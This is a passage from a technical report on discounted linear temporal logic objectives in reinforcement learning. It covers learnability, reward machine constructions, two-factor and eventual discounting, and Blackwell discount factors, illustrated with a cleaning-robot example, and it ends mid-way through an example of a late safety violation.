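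This proof gives very long horizons. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a formula with one operator needs 459 steps. Two operators need about 46,000 steps and three need about 4.6 million, because several rare events have to coincide. In discounted LTL, all three formulas need 459 steps. Part of the difference is an artefact of the proof. For F charger ∧ G ¬stairwell, it would be enough for both timers to have expired, even at different steps, and this has happened by step 527 with probability 99%.

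Uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. The paper's counterexample uses two labels, a and b, and the sequence abaabaaab…, in which each block of a's is one longer than the last. The objective gives this sequence a score of 0 and every other sequence a score of 1. It isn't continuous, because a run can match the sequence for any finite number of steps, then depart from it and still score 1. But a finite-memory policy in a finite MDP has probability 0 of producing the sequence, because that would require counting ever longer blocks. Every such policy therefore scores 1, and a learner can return any of them without sampling. Yang and colleagues know of no similar objective in the literature, and conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, known learnable objectives.

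(The paper states that every policy scores 1. A robot that controls the labels and can count without limit could produce the forbidden sequence on purpose, but this doesn't affect the conclusion, since the learner need not return such a policy.)

### Two discount factors and unlimited memory

Counting without limit is artificial in that example, but an optimal policy for discounted LTL can require it. Alur and colleagues show this with a three-state MDP and two different discount factors. Ordinary LTL never requires unlimited counting in a finite MDP.

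In the cleaning robot's version, the robot starts in a lift. At each step, the lift reaches the charging floor with probability p and otherwise keeps moving. At the charger, the robot can stay as long as it likes or leave for the store room, which locks behind it. The requirement is

F_λ₁ G_λ₂ charger ∧ F_λ₂ store room, with λ₁ < λ₂.

The first half asks for a long stay at the charger that begins early, and the second half for an early arrival in the store room. If the lift takes k steps and the robot stays at the charger for m steps, the score is

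min{ λ₁^k · (1 − λ₂^m), λ₂^(k+m) }.

A longer stay raises the first term and lowers the second. The best stay is the whole number just below or just above the point where they are equal, which is

m = log(1 + (λ₂/λ₁)^k) / log(1/λ₂).

Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, the ratio λ₂/λ₁ is above 1 and m grows with k. The table uses λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99.

| Steps in the lift | Best stay at the charger | Score |
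|---|---|---|
| 0 (the robot starts at the charger) | 69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 127 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 475 | 0.005 |

This happens because the delay reduces the factors on the two halves at different rates. After 50 steps in the lift, the factor on the charging half has fallen to 0.005, while the factor on the store room half is still 0.61. The overall score is the lower of the two halves' scores, so the robot does best by staying longer to raise the charging half's score. For long delays, each extra step in the lift adds about nine and a half steps to the best stay.

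An optimal robot therefore has to track how long it spent in the lift, and that time has no upper limit. A robot with 1,000 internal states can arrive at the charger in at most 1,000 of them, so it has at most 1,000 different plans for how long to stay. But the best length of stay depends on the delay in the lift and takes infinitely many values. For some delay the robot will stay for the wrong length of time, and since every delay has a positive probability, its expected score is below the optimum.

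A robot that stops counting falls only slightly short of the optimum. Suppose p = 0.1 and the robot stops counting at 50. The probability that it takes more than 50 steps to reach the charger is 0.005, and in those cases the best possible score is about 0.005, so its expected loss is less than 0.00003. Only exact optimality requires infinite memory, which is consistent with the result that finite memory is enough for every ε above 0.

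If the two factors are equal, the ratio λ₂/λ₁ is 1 and the delay disappears from the formula for m. When both are 0.99, the best stay is 69 steps regardless of the delay in the lift. This is why Alur and colleagues go on to study uniform discounting, in which every operator has the same factor.

### Exact synthesis with several factors

The remaining question is whether an algorithm can compute an optimal policy for a discounted LTL formula with several discount factors when all of the MDP's transition probabilities are known. Alur and colleagues listed this as open in 2023, and it still appears to be open in December 2026. *DeepLTL* (2024), which trains agents to follow many LTL instructions, notes that its objective coincides with the discounted score for formulas as simple as F_λ p. It leaves the relationship for more complex formulas to later work and doesn't address exact synthesis.

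An algorithm can solve the synthesis problem approximately by unrolling the known MDP to depth T and working backwards from the final scores. This is slow, but it gives the best value to within any chosen ε. But as with de Alfaro's fixpoints, an approximation can't determine whether the best value reaches a threshold when the two may be exactly equal.

The need for infinite memory doesn't by itself rule out an exact algorithm. The optimal policy in the lift example has a finite description, made up of a counter and a rule for calculating the stay. But the policy's value is a sum over infinitely many delays, each with its own rounded value of m, and has no obvious closed form.

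A related problem shows how hard exact questions about discounting can be. The target discounted-sum problem asks whether some infinite sequence of numbers from a given finite set has a discounted sum of exactly t. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, describe it as still open and as the core difficulty behind several open questions about MDPs. They solve a version in which a finite Markov chain generates the sequence at random, and can compute the probability that its discounted sum is exactly t. For MDPs, they can compute the best probability over finite-memory policies, but not over all policies.

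Bertrand and colleagues give an example in which a policy with infinite memory hits the target with probability 1, while every policy with finite memory hits it with probability 0. This gap cannot occur in strictly discounted LTL, where finite-memory policies can always come within ε of the optimum. Hitting a number exactly is a discontinuous objective, since a sequence can approach the target for a million steps and still miss it slightly. Bertrand and colleagues do not treat discounted LTL, so their results leave open whether its exact synthesis problem is equally hard.

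## From formula to rewards under a single discount factor

Suppose the robot earns 1 − λ for every step it stays out of the stairwell, and nothing more once it has entered. If it first enters at step n, it has collected n payments, and their discounted sum is

(1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(n−1)) = 1 − λ^n.

This is the discounted score of G ¬stairwell. If the robot never enters the stairwell, the rewards sum to 1, which is again the right score. A reward machine with two states, "no entry so far" and "entered", is enough to produce these rewards.

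Alur and colleagues construct a finite reward machine for every formula with uniform discounting and prove that the machine's discounted sum of rewards equals the formula's score on every run. A policy that maximises the expected discounted sum therefore also maximises the expected score. For G ¬stairwell, the two-state machine replaces the roughly 10^138 label histories that the algorithm in their PAC proof has to distinguish at λ = 0.99.

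### What a discounted "always" pays for

Discounted safety rewards the robot for each step before its first violation. With λ = 0.99, that reward is 0.01 at the start, 0.0037 at step 100 and about 0.0000004 at step 1,000. Once the robot has entered the stairwell, it has no incentive to leave or to avoid entering again.

An engineer could get the same behaviour by giving safe steps a reward of 0 and imposing a single penalty of 1 at the first entry. The discounted sum is then −λ^n, so a later violation is penalised less. This sum is always 1 less than before, so both schemes rank all policies in the same order.

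### Building the machine

The construction follows the structure of the formula, starting with single propositions and adding one operator at a time. Every reward along the way lies between 0 and 1 − λ. A machine's discounted rewards from step n onwards therefore sum to at most λ^n, the total when the reward is 1 − λ at every step from n on.

For a single proposition p, the machine checks the first label. If p is true, it gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step forever, for a discounted total of 1. Otherwise it gives no reward.

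Negating a formula replaces each reward c with (1 − λ) − c. A reward of 1 − λ at every step has a discounted total of 1, so the new total is 1 minus the old one. Negating the safety machine this way gives the machine for "eventually stairwell", which gives no reward until the first entry and 1 − λ at every step from then on, for a total of λ^n.

The construction for "next" adds a new initial state that gives no reward and starts the old machine one step later. The delay multiplies the old machine's discounted total reward by λ.

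Disjunction is harder because the score of "φ or ψ" is the larger of two scores, and early in a run it may be unclear which one that will be. The new machine runs the machines for φ and ψ side by side and stores their scaled difference,

D = (total of φ − total of ψ) / λ^n,

where n is the number of steps so far. If the two machines pay r₁ and r₂ at the next step, D becomes (D + r₁ − r₂)/λ. The new machine pays whatever the leading machine pays. If the lead changes hands, it pays the new leader's payment minus the amount by which that machine was behind. Its own total is therefore always the larger of the two totals so far.

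Dividing by λ^n makes it easy to see when the trailing machine can no longer overtake the other. The trailing machine can gain at most λ^n from now on, which is 1 on the scale of D. Once D reaches 1 or −1, the trailing machine can at best tie, so the new machine drops it and continues with the leading machine alone.

Take the formula F charger ∨ X store room with λ = 0.5. The robot starts in the lobby, is in the store room at step 1, and is at the charger from step 2 onward.

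| Step | Robot's location | F charger pays | X store room pays | D after the step | Disjunction pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lobby | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | store room | 0 | 0.5 | (0 + 0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | charger | dropped | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| 3 onwards | charger | dropped | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

The discounted sum is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5. This is correct because F charger scores 0.25 on this run and X store room scores 0.5.

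With λ = 0.5, two scores can always be compared by the first step at which their rewards differ. Every reward is either 0 or 0.5, so the rewards give the binary digits of the score, and the binary fraction with the larger digit at the first difference is at least as large as the other.

With a larger λ, the machine takes longer to choose between the two halves of a disjunction. Suppose λ = 2/3, the formula is charger ∨ X store room, and the robot starts at the charger and moves to the store room at step 1. The first half of the formula leads by 1/2 after one step, 3/4 after two and 9/8 after three. The machine drops the second half only after the third step, although the first half was certain to score 1 from the start.

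### "Eventually" and "until"

F φ is an infinite disjunction of φ now, φ one step later, φ two steps later, and so on. Its machine starts a new copy of the machine for φ at every step. It stores how far each copy is behind the best total so far, on the same scale as D, and drops any copy that is behind by 1 or more.

A copy that starts at step n can earn at most λ^n. Once the best total reaches that amount, the machine stops adding copies. For G F charger, the negation of F G ¬charger, this cut-off explains why late absences don't count. With λ = 0.99 and a visit to the charger every tenth step, the first nine-step gap gives the inner formula a value of 0.086. The machine adds no copies from step 245 onwards, so gaps that begin later can't affect the score.

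"Until" combines the two ideas. φ U ψ holds if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and ψ holds at the next step, and so on. Each alternative is a conjunction, so its score is a minimum, and the formula's score is the maximum over the alternatives. The machine keeps a set of copies for each alternative to find the minimum, and a set of alternatives to find the maximum. Alur and colleagues prove the key lemma for this case but omit the remaining details, which closely follow those for "eventually".

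### Why the machine stays finite

The disjunction machine needs only finitely many states, even though D can be any real number, because the construction preserves another property. On any path from a state back to itself, every transition gives the same reward, either 0 or 1 − λ.

The reward from each of the two machines in a disjunction can therefore change only a limited number of times before it becomes constant. If both machines then give the same reward, D is divided by λ at each step, so it either stays at 0 forever or reaches 1 or −1 within a bounded number of steps. If one gives 1 − λ and the other gives 0, the one giving 1 − λ must win within a bounded number of steps, even if it starts behind. Only finitely many values of D can occur before the race ends.

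For "eventually", all copies have a total reward of zero until one of them receives a nonzero reward, and during this time the machine merges copies that are in the same state. After the first nonzero reward, it adds new copies for only a bounded number of steps. This leaves the maximum over finitely many machines, so the argument for disjunction applies.

Several discount factors don't share a common scale. Suppose the machine discounts by 0.99 but the formula contains F charger with a factor of 0.9. After n steps without a visit, reaching the charger now must add 0.9^n to the value compared with never reaching it. The machine multiplies all rewards from step n onwards by at most 0.99^n, so before that discount the rewards in the two cases would have to differ by (0.9/0.99)^n. This difference changes with every n, and a finite machine can't produce infinitely many of them. No other finite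 machine would work for all formulas either, because it would imply a finite-memory optimal policy, and the robot in the lift had none.

### Policies and learning

To find a policy, we pair the robot's states with the machine's states, as Littman and colleagues did with their specification MDPs. The rewards in this product are the values the machine outputs.

For discounted rewards, this product has an optimal policy that depends only on the current pair, as *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) notes. In the original MDP, that policy uses the machine's state as its memory, so every uniformly discounted formula has an optimal policy with finite memory. If the transition probabilities are known, standard methods such as policy iteration or linear programming compute one exactly.

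If the probabilities are unknown, any learner for discounted rewards can work on the product, and the program can generate the pairs as the robot moves. Since Yang and colleagues showed that reward machines are PAC learnable, this gives a second proof of the learning guarantee for uniform discounting. This proof is also more practical when the machine is small, because the learner works on a product of moderate size instead of a tree of histories. The machine's transitions don't have to be learned, so one observed move of the robot can update the estimates for every state of the machine.

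### How large the machine gets

Alur and colleagues prove that the machine is finite but give no bound on its size. In their two worked examples, both with λ = 2/3, the machine has six states for F p and nine for p ∨ X q. Applying the same rules to p ∨ X q with other discount factors shows how the number of states grows.

| Discount factor | States for p ∨ X q |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 38 |
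| 0.99 | 599 |
| 0.999 | 8,293 |

Nearly all of these states only measure a lead that no longer affects the rewards. If p and q both hold when they should, the machine at λ = 0.99 counts for 459 steps before it drops the second half, and its reward stays the same throughout. Merging states that give the same rewards on every possible future leaves four states at any λ. The same step reduces the six-state machine for F p to two states.

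Some formulas, however, need a large machine. For the earlier requirement G p ∧ F ¬p, the robot had to count to 69 at λ = 0.99, so the machine must have at least 69 states. If the robot leaves at step 10, the machine gives the full reward for each of the next 11 steps, then one partial reward, then nothing. The robot gets more rewards if it leaves later, so the machine has to record how long the robot stayed.

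Nested operators could enlarge the machine much further, since "until" already uses sets of sets. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often this happens for the short formulas that engineers write. There also seems to be no published implementation of the construction. The closest software is *Mungojerrie*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the paper. They describe it as a framework for turning logical objectives into rewards. The tool's built-in translations are for ω-regular objectives, a class of undiscounted requirements that includes LTL.

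### Beyond the average score

The reduction maximises an average score, so it can favour a policy that fails in many runs. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the requirement is F charger. A detour always reaches the charger at step 2 and scores 0.25. A shortcut reaches it at step 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck forever, for an expected score of 0.3. Maximising the average therefore selects the shortcut, although the robot never reaches the charger in 40% of runs.

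One remedy is to assign a utility to each range of scores and maximise the expected utility. If scores of at least 0.25 have a utility of 1 and lower scores have a utility of 0, the detour has an expected utility of 1 and the shortcut 0.6. Ordinary reward methods can't handle such a utility directly, because the value of a further reward depends on how much the robot has already collected.

In *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs*, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) solve this problem for known MDPs. They build an automaton that reads a sequence of rewards and determines which of finitely many ranges contains its discounted sum. For each boundary between ranges, it tracks a gap, which is the discounted sum the remaining rewards would need to land exactly on the boundary. After a reward a, the gap g becomes (g − a)/λ, much as D does in a disjunction. When the remaining rewards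 can no longer close the gap, the side of the boundary on which the total falls is fixed.

Bertrand and colleagues' construction needs a number of states that grows linearly with the number of ranges. It relies on the fact that the distance between any two gaps grows by a factor of 1/λ at every step, so at most one boundary is unsettled after a short initial phase. The simple approach of running a separate automaton for each boundary in parallel would take exponentially many states in the number of ranges.

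If the utility is constant within each range, the algorithm computes the best expected utility exactly and a finite-memory policy that achieves it. If the utility varies within ranges at a bounded rate, the algorithm approximates the best expected utility to within any chosen ε. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning polynomial in the numerical values of the rewards and the boundaries' denominators, not in their number of digits.

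A much faster algorithm is unlikely, because the problem is PSPACE-hard even with λ = 0.5, three ranges and whole-number boundaries. The proof encodes a puzzle in which an agent's choices and fair coin flips alternately determine whether the next number on a list is added to a total. The agent must reach a target total with certainty. Multiplying the i-th number by 2^(i−1) cancels the discounting, and the utility is 1 only when the total exactly equals the target.

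The main restriction is that 1/λ must be a whole number, so λ can be at most 0.5. Within that limit, discounted LTL fits the method well because the first difference in rewards decides every comparison. The reward machines therefore only output 0 or 1 − λ, which can be rescaled to 0 and 1. The two constructions then combine into an exact algorithm for utilities over the scores of any uniformly discounted formula. But at λ = 0.5 the effective horizon for ε = 0.01 is only seven steps, and the case λ = 0.99 remains open. Bertrand and colleagues suggest an approximate automaton for other factors, though it could misclassify sums within ε of a boundary, and they say it would not preserve their guarantees where the utility jumps.

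For G ¬stairwell, a score of at least 1 − λ^H means that the robot stays out of the stairwell for the first H steps. Maximising the probability of such a score is therefore a finite-horizon problem, which a simple step counter solves with less computation. At λ = 0.5 and H = 20, the score threshold has a denominator of about half a million.

A range can also be a single number. A robot scores exactly 1 only if it never enters the stairwell, so with a utility of 1 for that score and 0 for all others, the expected utility is the ordinary satisfaction probability. The algorithm can maximise this probability in a known MDP. When a learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, the original impossibility theorem applies again, because the jump in utility at 1 removes the continuity that discounting had provided.

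## Methods that keep the undiscounted requirement

Several research groups keep the ordinary satisfaction probability as the goal and use discount factors only because standard learning methods need them. The discounted total then approximates the satisfaction probability, but it is hard to know how close to 1 the factors must be for the approximation to select the right policy.

### Two discount factors

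*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from an automaton for the formula, like the one in the impossibility proof. A run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. For G F charger, the automaton is in an accepting state whenever the robot is at its charger. For G ¬stairwell, it stays in an accepting state until the robot first enters the stairwell, then moves permanently to a rejecting state. For F G charger, the robot gets an extra action for guessing when its final stay at the charger begins. If it leaves the charger after taking this action, the run fails.

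The learner works on pairs of a robot state and an automaton state, with two discount factors.

| Automaton state | Reward | Factor on everything later |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − λ_A | λ_A |
| any other | 0 | λ |

De Alfaro's two-factor equation for the charger follows the same rules, with a for λ and b for λ_A. There, a had to reach 1 before b did. Bozkurt and colleagues let both approach 1 together, provided that

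(1 − λ) / (1 − λ_A) → 0,

which means that λ has to approach 1 faster. One suitable sequence pairs λ_A = 0.99 with λ = 0.9999, then 0.999 with 0.999999, and so on.

To see why the expected return then tends to the satisfaction probability, take first the runs that satisfy the formula. Suppose such a run returns to an accepting state every n steps on average. Counted from that state, its expected return is at least

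1 / (1 + n(1 − λ)/(1 − λ_A)),

which tends to 1 for any fixed n. The steps before the first of these recurring visits multiply the return by a power of λ, which also tends to 1. A run that violates the formula makes only finitely many accepting visits. If it makes b of them, its return is at most 1 − λ_A^b, which tends to 0 as λ_A approaches 1. Satisfying runs therefore count for 1 in the limit and violating runs for 0, so the average is the satisfaction probability.

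The next table gives the return of a robot that starts at its charger and comes back at regular intervals forever. The correct value for G F charger is 1 in every row.

| Steps from one visit to the next | Both factors 0.99 | λ_A = 0.99, λ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.50 |

The second factor makes little difference to simple safety. For G ¬stairwell, every step before the first entry is accepting, so λ never applies and the return is 1 − λ_A^n, the same score as in discounted LTL. The difference is that the designer here intends to push λ_A towards 1 until the discounting no longer matters.

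Bozkurt and colleagues prove that some discount factor below 1 is enough. Only finitely many policies depend on the current pair alone, so there is a smallest positive difference d between two such policies' satisfaction probabilities. Once every policy's return is within d/2 of its satisfaction probability, the policy with the best return also has the best probability. But d depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Shao (2025) argues more generally, in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, that it is unclear how to choose the settings that optimality proofs for LTL methods rely on.

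In their own tests, Bozkurt and colleagues used the factors in the last column of the table. In one grid, a robot had to settle in a safe cell without touching an unsafe one, and each move went sideways with probability 0.2. The shortest route from one corner touched an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that avoids unsafe cells with probability 1. In a second grid, it learned to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, a task with 940 pairs of states. Slips are frequent in these grids, so the tests don't show how the method handles hazards with a probability of one in a million.

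### Counting visits instead of steps

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, simplify the scheme by setting λ to 1. Only accepting visits then trigger a discount, however much time passes between them. They call this eventual discounting. Every regular charger schedule in the table now scores exactly 1. Their own version gives a reward of 1 per visit instead of 1 − λ_A, which only changes the scale.

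The remaining error comes from runs that violate the formula after many accepting visits. Let O be the largest expected number of such visits on violating runs, over all policies. The policy with the best return then falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

2 · log(1/λ_A) · O.

In a finite MDP, O is finite but can be very large. On the sloping side of the corridor, the robot makes about 1/h safe passes before it falls, so O is at least about 1/h. For a hazard of one in a million, λ_A must exceed 0.999999975 to bring the bound below 0.05. Voloshin and colleagues say that when O is infinite, some bad policies are indistinguishable from the best ones "until the heat death of the universe", and concede that the problem is still not PAC learnable.

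Their case against discounting every step is an example that is easy to restate for the robot. The requirement is G F charger. The robot can patrol a loop that passes the charger every second step, which satisfies the requirement with probability 1. Or it can try the door of a charging room. With probability 0.99 it gets in and is at a charger at every step from then on, and otherwise it is locked out forever. With a reward of 1 per visit and ordinary discounting, the totals are

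loop: 1/(1 − λ²)
room: 0.99/(1 − λ).

At λ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 50 for the loop and 99 for the room, so the robot tries the door. Eventual discounting raises the loop's return to 100 and leaves the room's at 99, so the robot patrols the loop.

Increasing λ doesn't fix this. If the door opens with probability α, ordinary discounting favours the room whenever λ is above 1/α − 1. For α = 0.6, this means every λ above 2/3, even though the door locks the robot out in 40% of runs. According to a caption in the paper, the failure occurs at every discount factor, but the paper's formula gives this threshold. The rewards measure how often the robot charges, while the requirement is only that it never stops coming back.

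Eventual discounting does not reward promptness. A robot that first reaches its charger after ten million steps earns as much for F charger as one that gets there in ten. If the robot can wait without risk, "go now" and "wait one step, then go" have the same value at every step. A robot that always breaks this tie by waiting never arrives, even if its value estimates are perfect.

Bozkurt and colleagues keep λ below 1 for a related reason. When λ is 1, the value equations can have several solutions, like the equation x = x for the robot locked in a closet. If all the estimates start at 1, Q-learning cannot lower them.

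*DeepLTL* works through the charging-room example with the same 0.99 and agrees that ordinary discounting picks the wrong action. It still uses ordinary discounting, arguing that users often prefer an agent that finishes sooner, even if it succeeds slightly less often. Its agents, trained with discount factors from 0.94 to 0.998, completed 16 complex finite tasks in 86% to 100% of episodes. The paper leaves experiments with eventual discounting to future work, so these results don't show how many failures the discounting caused.

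### The Blackwell discount factor

Ordinary rewards don't have the charging-room problem for "always" and "eventually". The two-state reward machine for G ¬stairwell, rescaled to give a reward of 1 per safe step, has a long-run average of 1 if the robot never enters the stairwell and 0 if it ever does. The expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying the requirement, and the same holds for the F charger machine.

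David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy also maximises the average reward. At a given discount factor λ, however, other policies might tie with it but do worse at higher λ. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) therefore defines the Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted-optimal policy is optimal in Blackwell's sense. An engineer who knows this number can pick any larger λ, solve an ordinary discounted problem and get a policy that is also optimal without discounting.

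They prove that the number exists in every finite MDP. For a fixed policy that looks only at the current state, the discounted values solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain λ. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in λ, and so is the difference between two policies' values. Unless this difference is zero for every λ, it is zero at only finitely many values of λ. There are finitely many such policies and states, so above some λ less than 1, the order of the policies' values no longer changes in any state.

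Suppose, for example, that the robot can cross a wet passage once, with probability 0.02 of ending up in the stairwell, and then dock forever. The alternative is to patrol a dry corridor forever with hazard h per pass. Crossing and docking has satisfaction probability 0.98 and patrolling has 0. The expected discounted losses are 0.02λ for crossing and λh/(1 − λ + λh) for patrolling, and they are equal at

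λ = (1 − 50h) / (1 − h).

| Hazard of the patrol | Blackwell discount factor | 1/(1 − λ), in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 0.951 | 20 |
| 10^−4 | 0.9951 | 204 |
| 10^−6 | 0.999951 | about 20,400 |
| 10^−9 | 0.999999951 | about 20 million |

Below the threshold, the optimal discounted policy is to patrol until the robot falls. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) recalls that the discount factors of any finite MDP split into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. This example has two such intervals.

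The number of states and actions is the same in every row, but the threshold tends to 1 as h tends to 0, so no λ chosen in advance is high enough for all MDPs of this size. Upper bounds on the threshold exist, but they need more information than the MDP's size. Grand-Clément and Petrik's bounds require rational rewards and probabilities. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, use the number of states, the largest reward and the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and note that a bound is impossible without such an assumption. If the hazard is one in a million, that denominator is at least a million.

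The threshold also depends on the number of states. Allamigeon and colleagues cite examples with n states in which 1/(1 − λ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3), which is about a million for 60 states. They also note that a common denominator arises naturally when someone estimates the probabilities by counting transitions in a dataset. However, the resulting threshold applies to the estimated MDP, so a hazard that never occurred in the data has no effect on it.

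A learner needs both a λ above the Blackwell discount factor and an accuracy finer than the gap in discounted value between the best policy and the next best. In the corridor with one safe and one sloping side, the safe side is better at every λ above 0, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0. But at any fixed λ, the difference between the sides approaches 0 as h does, so a learner that is accurate only to within ε can't tell which is better when h is small enough. If an engineer could compute a sufficient λ and accuracy from the numbers of states and actions, any PAC algorithm for discounted rewards would also learn G ¬stairwell, which the impossibility theorem rules out.

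### Guarantees from extra knowledge

The most direct way around the theorem is to know a lower bound p on every transition probability that isn't zero. If an action could lead to the stairwell, n tries would miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^n. For this to be below δ, the learner needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is 2,995 tries. After that many clean passes on one side of the corridor, the learner can conclude with 95% confidence that the hazard there is exactly zero.

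Knowing which transitions are possible helps with every LTL formula, because of a standard reduction that *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* describes. The first step is to find the states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, and it requires knowing only which transitions are possible. For G ¬stairwell, one such state is the dock that locks the robot in place. The second step is to maximise the probability of reaching these states, which is an "eventually" problem.

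A bound on how long the system takes to return to a state can replace an assumption about probabilities. Earlier work that Grand-Clément and Petrik list assumes such a bound, which is enough to find a discount factor that gives optimal average reward. The two-factor scheme illustrates why the bound helps, since the scheme's error for satisfying runs depends on the return time n.

A newer quantity of this kind is the expected conditional distance, which Svoboda and colleagues introduced for MDPs in 2024. It is the smallest average number of steps to the target, counting only runs that reach it, among the policies with the best chance of reaching it. In the lobby from the impossibility proof, this distance is 1/p, so any known upper bound on it excludes lobbies with very small p.

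Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, extend the idea to games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other to avoid it. If the distance is at most L, they replace the endless game by one with

H = 2(L + 1)/ε

steps. This works because at most a fraction ε/2 of the successful runs can take longer than 2/ε times their average length. The other ε/2 is the allowance for learning errors. With L = 100 and ε = 0.1, the horizon is 2,020 steps.

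One of their examples resembles the robot's corridor. The player who wants to avoid the target has two options. The first reaches the target with probability 0.8 and otherwise never does. The second reaches it with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise changes nothing, so it eventually reaches the target with probability 1. Over 100 steps, the second option's risk is only about 0.095, and it looks like the better choice for horizons up to 1,608 steps. The distance in this game is 1,001, which for ε = 0.1 gives a horizon of 20,040 steps, long enough to show that the second option is worse. Several simpler definitions of distance that they considered give values of 2 or less, and the resulting horizons are too short to show this.

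Given L, the number of samples grows at most on the order of

|S|³ |A| L⁷ / ε¹⁰,

ignoring logarithms. This is polynomial but steep, since halving ε multiplies it by about a thousand. Each player sees only its own states and runs its own algorithm. Both have to cooperate during training, because an opponent who ended every practice game at once would leave the other player with nothing to learn from.

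Where L would come from is less clear. A known minimum probability p gives a bound of (1/p)^|S|, which for p = 0.01 and ten states is 10^20 steps. The true distance can be far smaller, but Asadi and colleagues leave better estimates to future work. (They also state that the distance is finite in every game. This seems to need an opponent whose action is a fixed function of the current state, since one who may stall for any length of time before taking a risk can make it as large as it likes.)

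### Optimal from some unknown stage onwards

Learning does not require this knowledge if the algorithm has no fixed stopping time. The 2024 algorithm by Le and colleagues translates an LTL formula into average rewards and solves a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. It relies on Blackwell's result but does not require the threshold's value, and the satisfaction probabilities of its policies converge to the highest achievable probability.

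The method of stages in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* has the stronger guarantee that only optimal policies appear from some stage onwards. The permitted error at stage k is 2^−k, which eventually falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within the permitted error is then optimal. The permitted failure probabilities shrink at the same rate and have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1.

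The paper also bounds the gap from below. If D is the largest common denominator for any action's transition probabilities, the gap is at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

For three states, two actions and D = 100, this is about 4 × 10^−30, so the proof guarantees optimal policies only from stage 98. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies settled much earlier, at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, the dining philosophers, the method found the right policy long before a user could confirm it from the upper and lower bounds on the value, which only began to converge around stage 16. This delay makes it hard to decide when to deploy the policy.

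### Finite traces

Finite-trace LTL evaluates the same operators on runs that end. As in the comparison by Alur and colleagues, "infinitely often" then means "at the last step", so a robot that charges only at the last step of a 1,000-step run satisfies G F charger. To require regular charging, the engineer has to write a deadline into the formula, such as a visit in every 50 steps.

Restricting a requirement to finite runs restores the learning guarantee only if the engineer also fixes the run length H. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* notes that finite-trace goals are "eventually" goals, because a run succeeds when the formula's automaton reaches an accepting state. If runs can have any finite length, the lobby problem is therefore as hard as before. With H fixed, all steps up to H count in full and later steps are ignored, whereas discounting reduces the weight gradually. The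 best policy may also depend on the step number, and the requirement no longer prevents a robot from taking the stairs after step H.

### What the engineer has to supply

| Method | What must be known in advance | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted LTL | only the chosen λ | PAC learning of the discounted score |
| Two discount factors | how close to 1 they must be, which depends on the MDP | best satisfaction probability above the threshold |
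| Eventual discounting | a limit on accepting visits in violating runs | satisfaction probability within a computable distance of the best |
| λ above the Blackwell discount factor | a bound that uses the denominator of the probabilities | exactly optimal average reward, if the MDP is known |
| Minimum transition probability | a positive lower bound p | PAC learning of the satisfaction probability |
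| Expected conditional distance | an upper bound L | PAC learning of "eventually", with polynomially many samples |
| Learning in stages | nothing | only optimal policies after some unknown stage |
| Fixed finite horizon | only the chosen H | PAC learning of the requirement up to step H |

Methods that depend on facts about the environment can fail badly when an assumption is wrong. Suppose an engineer assumes that no transition has a probability below 0.001, but the sloping side has a hazard of one in a million. The 2,995 test passes on that side are all clean with probability 0.997. The learner then classifies the side as safe and may return a policy whose estimated satisfaction probability is 1 but whose true satisfaction probability is 0. A discounted learner with λ = 0.99 might choose the same side, but its guarantee would still hold, because it only guarantees a discounted score within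 ε of the best.

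## A late violation: what safety meaning is lost

The discounted score can rank a policy that is certain to break a safety requirement above one that never breaks it, which limits the value of any guarantee about the score. The example below is original to this report. Its numbers follow from the scoring rules of Alur and colleagues, with λ = 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

The cleaning robot has to reach its charger and always stay out of the stairwell, written as F charger ∧ G ¬stairwell. A shortcut gets it to the charger at step 10, but a door locks behind it, and the floor on that side is slowly tilting. The robot slides into the stairwell at step 500, whatever it does in the meantime. The safe route reaches the charger at step 30, and the robot can stay docked there forever.

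| | Shortcut | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Score of F charger | 0.99^10 = 0.904 | 0.99^30 = 0.740 |
| Score of G ¬stairwell | 1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993 | 1 |
| Score of both (the smaller one) | 0.904 | 0.740 |
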